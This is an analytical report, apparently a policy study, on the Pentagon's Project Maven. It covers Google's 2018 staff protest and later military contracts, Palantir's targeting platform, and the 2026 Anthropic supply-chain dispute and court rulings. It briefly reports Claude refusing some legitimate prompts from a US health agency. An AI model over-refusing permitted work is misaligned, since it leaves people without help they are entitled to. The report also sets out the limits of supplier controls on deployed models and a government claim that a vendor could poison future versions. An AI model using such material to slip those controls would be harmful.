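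When reporters found out, Google described its contribution as modest. According to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018), a spokesperson said the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

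The leaked documents describe a larger role for Google. It used free software to build a custom product, and its engineers worked continually with the military to improve it, including its user interface. In October 2017, a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product. Testing was due to start in June 2018. The first version was meant to detect and classify objects and do limited tracking, and Google was considering harder tasks.

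### The 2018 protest

Employees learned of the project in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's report on 6 March. In a letter reproduced by IT-Online (2018), staff then told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

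More than 3,100 employees had signed the petition by 4 April, according to The Washington Times (2018). By mid-May it had nearly 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen people had left in what Gizmodo (2018) reported as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Academics backed the protesters in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* (2018).

The petition had little visible effect at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept published emails that gave higher figures on 31 May, and the next day Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The timing suggests that the leak and the bad publicity contributed to the decision, along with the petition, though employees probably caused much of the publicity.

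On 7 June Google published its AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that Google would not support AI for weaponised systems but would keep helping the military in other ways. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

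The principles probably would not have prohibited Maven. Google could have argued that the main purpose of software that marks vehicles for an analyst is to sort video. The protesters had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, which would have left much less room for interpretation.

Google's departure was incomplete. In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019), senior Google executive Kent Walker wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

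### Testing the arguments against Maven's record

The protesters argued that Google was responsible for what its customers did with its technology. Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The protesters replied in their letter that the military could easily use the software to help with those tasks once Google delivered it.

The protesters were right that "non-offensive uses only" was a poor guide to how Maven would later be used, though it may have accurately described the pilot project. The first algorithms were already supporting drone missions in December 2017, before most Google employees had heard of the project. After Google left, Maven reportedly led to the attack near Barisha and helped narrow down targets for air strikes. However, there is no public evidence that any of Google's code contributed to a later strike.

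The academics warned in their letter that commanders would be tempted to reduce human review as they came to trust the software. This has partly come true in that some reviews appear to be very quick, though a person still approves every target.

Supporters replied that better image recognition could save civilians, but the evidence from Somalia and from individual strikes is still inconclusive. Better evidence would not necessarily have changed the protesters' minds, because someone who thinks a strike is unjustified has no reason to help make it more accurate. IT-Online reports that the protesters believed the technology could make drone strikes more accurate but still wanted Google to stay out of it.

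Another reply was that a democracy's armed forces need the best available tools. Drew Cukor told technology companies in 2017 that the United States was in an AI arms race and could succeed only with commercial partners. The war in Ukraine best supports this view because US forces used MSS to help a country under invasion find Russian equipment. If every company had refused to work on military image recognition, Ukraine would not have had that help. But a company that builds a general targeting system cannot limit it to wars its employees support, and US forces later used MSS in the war with Iran.

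Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, argues that companies can allow some military uses, such as missile defence, and forbid others, such as targeting without human control. Someone can want these limits and still believe that democracies must stay ahead of China in military AI. This is a reasonable answer to the arms-race argument, but it works only if the military accepts the limits and someone can check that it follows them.

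The prediction that other companies would do the work anyway was correct. Amazon had competed for the contract and was already handling some of Maven's computing, and Palantir took over after Google left. By 2022 the team had more than 1,500 algorithms to choose from, so no single supplier was likely to be essential. The prediction is weaker as a moral argument for taking the work, because it would excuse anyone who has a competitor. It can also be self-fulfilling. If each company takes the work because it expects the others to, nobody finds out whether a joint refusal would have changed the military's terms.

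### Clarifai

Clarifai, a small New York image-recognition company, also worked on Maven. Its role became widely known in June 2018 through a lawsuit. A former employee alleged that Clarifai had dismissed her for asking it to tell the Pentagon and other customers that someone had broken into one of its servers in 2017. Matthew Zeiler, the founder, replied in a blog post that the breach had affected only "an isolated research server" and that Clarifai had told customers after an outside security audit. He also confirmed the Maven contract and defended it as a way to save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

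There is no public evidence that the intruder copied or altered any of Clarifai's models. But the lawsuit shows that employees in conflict with their employer can still be useful to the military, since a customer may have no other way to learn of a supplier's security failure.

In January 2019 several Clarifai employees, worried that their work might contribute to automated warfare, posted an open letter on a company message board. The New York Times reported that Zeiler then told a staff meeting that Clarifai's technology would one day contribute to autonomous weapons. Clarifai continued to work for the military. Image recognition was its main product, while Google could easily give up one contract and had a huge consumer business to protect.

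### The end of Google's weapons pledge

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles it had adopted that year. But in December 2022 it won a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, according to The Next Web. Google's pledge covered weapons but not general computing services.

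Google bought DeepMind, the London AI company that now builds its Gemini models, in 2014 after promising that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5 percent of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google kept the contracts. On 4 February 2025 it removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement.

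Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind, objects that this is no longer a principle. A company commits in advance so that it can't talk itself out of the commitment under pressure, and a promise to judge each case as it arises doesn't prevent this.

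A year after the change, on 11 February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, despite having advanced in it. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This supports Hassabis's claim that case-by-case review can still lead Google to turn down a weapons project.

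Such a review works much less well for general-purpose AI. On 28 April 2026 Google confirmed that it would let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't see what users on those networks do with it. A reviewer can reject a proposal to control drone swarms but won't see a later decision to use Gemini in targeting.

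The agreement also differs from Maven in the type of model involved. Google was building an object detector for Maven, while Gemini is a general model that handles text and images. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher says current models of this kind are too large and slow to run on a drone. They could still run in a data centre and help analysts with images, and the NGA wants to use industry's large models for more of its work. There is no public evidence that Gemini produces any of Maven's detections.

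### Letters, resignations and a union

Google's employees have sent management several letters about military work since 2018:

| Date | Signatures | Request | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 3,100, later nearly 4,000 | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Did not renew the contract |
| May 2024 | about 200, all at DeepMind | Drop military contracts | Kept the contracts |
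| February 2026 | more than 100, later about 250 | Limit military use of Gemini | Signed the classified agreement in April |
| April 2026 | more than 580, later about 1,000 | Refuse classified work | Confirmed the agreement the next day |

The February 2026 letter went to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, who organised the letter, expected Google to ignore another mass petition and thought losing a few hard-to-replace researchers would worry Pichai more. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Under the proposal, Google's AI staff would learn from a yearly report if the company's leaders had overridden the body. Hassabis referred the proposal to policy staff, but Turner had not received an assessment of it when Google signed.

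Workers also tried to coordinate across companies. More than 500 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The attempt failed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI signed Pentagon agreements before Google did, and that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

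Several people then left Google. Turner resigned over the agreement, and in June a Google director did too, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Dean left in August without publicly linking the decision to the Pentagon. In October the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, saying that Google appeared to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; Wang, 2026) relays his comments from a BBC report.

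Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same month over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the classified agreement became public. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation. About a third of the April letter's signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation, although Google says it has strict policies against it.

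In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed several employees who had protested against its sales to the Israeli military. That September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted, as Google had in 2018, when staff protests coincided with a damaging news story about a specific use. Neither the Nimbus dispute nor the Microsoft one was mainly about image recognition.

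At DeepMind, the protest has turned into a union campaign. UK staff voted to unionise in May 2026, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Talks with the company failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to order a formal ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the union would cover about 1,000 people and that Google must by law respect the result. A Google spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says the union would cover 1,200 people and that organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

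### What the protests changed

The 2018 protest led Google to leave Maven, but there is little sign that it slowed the programme. A month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million, and the programme's budget grew from an initial $70 million to $221 million by fiscal 2020. More than 60 sites were using Maven by the end of 2018. Google stayed until March 2019, which left nine months to arrange a handover. The new company had to learn the work, which may have caused a small delay, but no public record measures one.

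Google's own rules changed more. For almost seven years it was publicly committed to not working on weapons, and it gave up at least one large contract partly because of its principles. Management eventually removed the commitment, which it could do without anyone else's consent.

The protest also affected Google's reputation at the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, as quoted by Turner, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven and might back out again. Their reluctance may have delayed the classified agreement but did not prevent it. It may also have encouraged the Pentagon to seek terms that give suppliers less say. If so, the 2018 protest made later limits harder to negotiate.

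Later protests have had even less effect on the terms. Google's agreement mentions autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the protesters' two main concerns, but experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Legal experts also consider it more permissive than OpenAI's.

### Why staff had more leverage in 2018

In 2018 AI engineers were scarce and technology companies were hiring rapidly, so the threat of resignations was serious. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs have since weakened employees' position. Companies also hope that AI can replace some engineers.

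Employees could also organise more easily in 2018. They learned about Maven from an internal mailing list and discussed it on Google's own channels. Laura Nolan says that the company has since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the 2026 agreement. This may partly explain why a smaller share of staff signed in 2026. Nearly 4,000 employees signed in 2018, just under 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. About 1,000 signed in 2026, when Alphabet had 190,000 employees, or about 0.5 percent.

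Maven was also easy to protest against because it was a single project with a clear purpose, and staff could ask Google to end it. An employee who improves Gemini today helps students, programmers and the Pentagon at once, and cannot find out whether that work contributed to a military strike.

Leaving Maven cost Google little, since even the hoped-for $250 million a year was only about 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Refusing was riskier by 2026, because the Pentagon had labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it rejected similar terms. Google could also point out that its main competitors had already signed.

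Employees still have some leverage, because a few researchers are very hard to replace. Turner's plan relied on this, but it would have worked only if someone like Dean had threatened to leave before Google signed. There is no public sign that anyone did.

A recognised union would give employees a lasting right to negotiate, which they did not have in 2018. But compulsory recognition in the UK normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, so the union could negotiate a right to refuse military projects only if Google agreed to discuss it. Even then, Google could give the work to staff in another country.

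## Contract terms and dependence on suppliers

No single company controls Maven. The NGA produces the vision models with help from contractors, Palantir owns the software that displays the models' detections, and until 2026 Anthropic supplied a language model inside that software. Whether a supplier can stop a use it objects to depends on the contract and on whose computers run its product.

### How the Pentagon bought Maven

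The Pentagon traditionally writes detailed requirements for a weapon, pays a company to develop it and then orders production. This process works badly for software that changes every few weeks. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," said Drew Cukor, Maven's founding chief, whom Probasco quotes.

Maven's team relied mainly on a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals that sets goals and leaves the methods to the bidders. The team treated the software as permanent research and development, so companies could keep changing it without a separate production contract. Seventy percent of the funding came through one such announcement, managed by the Army's research laboratory, and other flexible research agreements supplemented it.

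ECS Federal, the contractor that had brought in Google, hired and replaced subcontractors during the project. At least 21 companies took part, and possibly as many as 70. At various times, two of them built competing user interfaces and two provided cloud computing, while another, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the team had managed its contracts successfully, and mainly recommended that it write down its methods so that others could copy them.

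The arrangement was hard on small companies. Some contractors started work before they had a contract, and others took part at a loss. A start-up can't do either for long, so a system designed to attract many suppliers may still have favoured those with the most money.

### Who owns what

Cukor followed the rule that the vendor owns the intellectual property in the platform and the government owns what is configured on top of it. Palantir therefore kept the rights to its core software, while the government got the rights to the logic written specifically for Maven.

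Suppose staff set up MSS to send an alert whenever a detection labelled "launcher" appears within 30 kilometres of a friendly base. The government owns that rule, but Palantir owns the program that runs it. If the Pentagon changed suppliers, it could keep the rule, but someone would probably have to rebuild and test it in the new software.

The rule on ownership made it easier to attract commercial companies, which would be unlikely to hand over their main product for one contract. It also spared the government the cost of developing a platform from scratch. But every alert, menu and workflow that users add to the platform makes it more expensive to switch to another.

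### Palantir's growing role

Palantir began as one of many Maven suppliers under ECS Federal and later became a joint lead contractor. Its engineers worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments, which helped them fit the software to the way the soldiers worked. The sums involved then grew quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Army awards Palantir $480 million over five years to expand MSS |
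| March 2025 | NATO buys its own version |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the contract ceiling to $1.3 billion through 2029 |
| March 2026 | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that MSS become a program of record by the end of September |
| 2027 budget | The Pentagon requests $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |

The 2024 contract expanded MSS from a prototype with few users to a system for thousands of people at five combatant commands and on the Joint Staff, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The contract's ceiling averages $96 million a year, but actual spending may be lower. The 2027 request is hard to compare with that figure because CSIS doesn't say how much of the request would go to the Joint Fires Network, another battle management platform. If MSS got half of the request, it would receive about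 12 times the 2024 contract's yearly average.

NATO's Communications and Information Agency completed its purchase of MSS on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations and planned to start using the system within 30 days. A shared platform makes it easier to exchange intelligence, since MSS can restrict what each user sees according to role and clearance. These controls helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. But sharing the platform also makes the European allies dependent on an American company for targeting software, and they might have little recourse if the company's terms or US policy changed.

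### One platform or several

The main argument for a single platform is that it needs fewer connections. Connecting each of Central Command's 179 data sources directly to eight separate tools could take 1,432 links, while connecting the sources and the tools to one platform takes 187. A new sensor needs only one link, and everyone who uses the platform can see its data.

A single platform can also use AI from several companies. Palantir told Albon that it would integrate other companies' AI under the 2024 contract, and in March 2026 it described feeding detections from an outside system into MSS. The Pentagon can therefore replace a vision model without replacing the map that displays its results.

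Replacing the map would be much harder. A Pentagon threat to leave Palantir would not be very credible, because leaving would mean retraining more than 100,000 users during other operations. In Maven's early years, by contrast, the Pentagon could compare two interfaces and drop the worse one. With a single platform, an outage, a security breach or a dispute over terms could also affect every command at once. Other suppliers would depend on Palantir too, since their products have to work with its software.

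These objections are mostly about one company owning the platform, and the benefits come mostly from sharing data connections. The Pentagon could therefore keep most of the benefits and reduce the risk by requiring that its data and configurations work in a rival product. It could test this each year by running an exercise on another company's interface. It is unclear whether Palantir's contracts give the Pentagon the rights it would need.

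### What Anthropic supplied and what it refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed how disruptive dependence on a supplier can be. Anthropic's Claude models reached MSS through Palantir, which announced a partnership with the company in November 2024. Claude let users question the system in ordinary language and helped them find patterns in reports and detections. It didn't produce Maven's detections, so removing it wouldn't change them.

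Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The main public record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,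 refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began a day later, and US forces reportedly used Claude in it through MSS.

### The Pentagon's case

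Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights, within the law. On this view, a software company shouldn't choose targets, just as a missile manufacturer doesn't. A private restriction can also be vague. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could cover a weapon that picks its own target, and a broader reading might include software that ranks targets for a person to approve. An officer unsure which reading the supplier prefers may hesitate at a critical moment.

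Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

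The Pentagon had no easy substitute, either. Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. Ending its own contract with Anthropic would also have left Claude inside other companies' products, including Palantir's. This is probably the best reason for using a supply-chain law instead of buying from someone else, though the court noted that Michael did not mention it in his original memo.

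### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a supplier knows its own model's failures best. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the one its executive had asked about. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

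A promise to use AI lawfully also restricts the Pentagon less than it may seem. US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore allow whatever the next version permits, unless Congress passes a law against it.

The Pentagon's conduct is the best evidence against the security label. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in place. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

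The two restrictions would also have had little effect on MSS as the Pentagon describes it, because a person approves every target. Much of the dispute was about future uses and who gets to set limits. The Pentagon had reasonable grounds to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, but much weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

### Two laws and two court rulings

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

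| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | 2010 law on military purchases | Temporarily blocked the designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | 2018 supply-chain law | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | 2010 law | Set the designation aside |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | 2018 law | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

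The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The California court found that this means covert acts and doesn't apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then, the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation and instead argued that the company might "poison" a future version. The court found no evidence for this claim and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to end all business with the company.

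The 2018 law is broader. The majority in Washington read it to cover the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

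This reading could apply to any AI company, because they all shape their next models through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law required deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

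The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about free speech. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The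 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Which models replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. There is no clear public account of whether MSS met that deadline or which model replaced Claude.

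OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are obvious candidates because all three agreed in the spring to supply AI for classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run in MSS. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said only that its products would "probably" work with other language models in future. Reports from 2025 describe a "model hub" in MSS that already offered models from OpenAI and Meta. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Michael's account of a single vendor, unless those models ran only on less restricted networks.

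Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one model. Having two or three models ready would make the next dispute less disruptive, but it wouldn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir's platform.

### What a supplier can enforce

A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. The supplier loses most of that control when the model moves to a classified network, and loses even more when it hands a vision model over to the customer outright, along with the right to modify it.

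| Type of limit | Language model on the supplier's computers | Language model on a classified network | Vision model handed over outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Supplier can check for breaches | Supplier can't see breaches | Supplier can't see breaches |
| Filter on requests | Can block a request | Claude's version only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't read | None, since there are no written requests |
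| Refusals learned in training | Work, though imperfectly | Can still work, but the customer tests the model first | None |
| Withdrawal | Supplier can end access at once | Supplier can only withhold the next version | Customer can keep and retrain the model |

The middle column draws on evidence that Anthropic gave the California court and the government did not rebut. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions and relied on the customer's promise to follow them.

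A company could learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor. But asking questions is risky, because the Pentagon cited one Anthropic executive's question as a reason to distrust the company. Even with proof of a breach, a supplier might only be able to sue or refuse further work, after the operation was over.

Refusals built into a model don't depend on the supplier monitoring how it is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. But refusals can respond only to the information the model receives. If a user asks for a summary of all vehicles near a bridge, nothing in the request may indicate whether it is for a traffic study or a strike.

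The supplier's main remaining leverage is withholding the next version, because language models improve so quickly that an old version soon becomes a handicap. But the Washington court treated a supplier's influence over future versions as part of the security risk, so a company that threatened to withhold a new version could strengthen the case for excluding it.

### Why vision models are different

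An object detector has even less information than a language model about what it is being used for. It marks a truck the same way whether the user is planning a relief convoy or an air strike, so a company can't train it to refuse military targeting and still find trucks for other purposes.

A supplier could leave out a class, for instance by delivering a detector that marks vehicles but not people. A customer that has the weights can still fine-tune the detector on its own labelled pictures of people. A licence could forbid this, but the supplier would again have trouble discovering a breach.

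Having the weights doesn't make the military fully independent of the supplier, because a detector needs retraining when conditions change, as Maven's did in the snow in Ukraine. If the supplier refused to do this, the military could hire another company, provided it held the weights, the labelled images and the right to modify the model. If the original supplier had kept any of these, the new company might have to start again from a public model, and the old detector would keep missing targets in the meantime.
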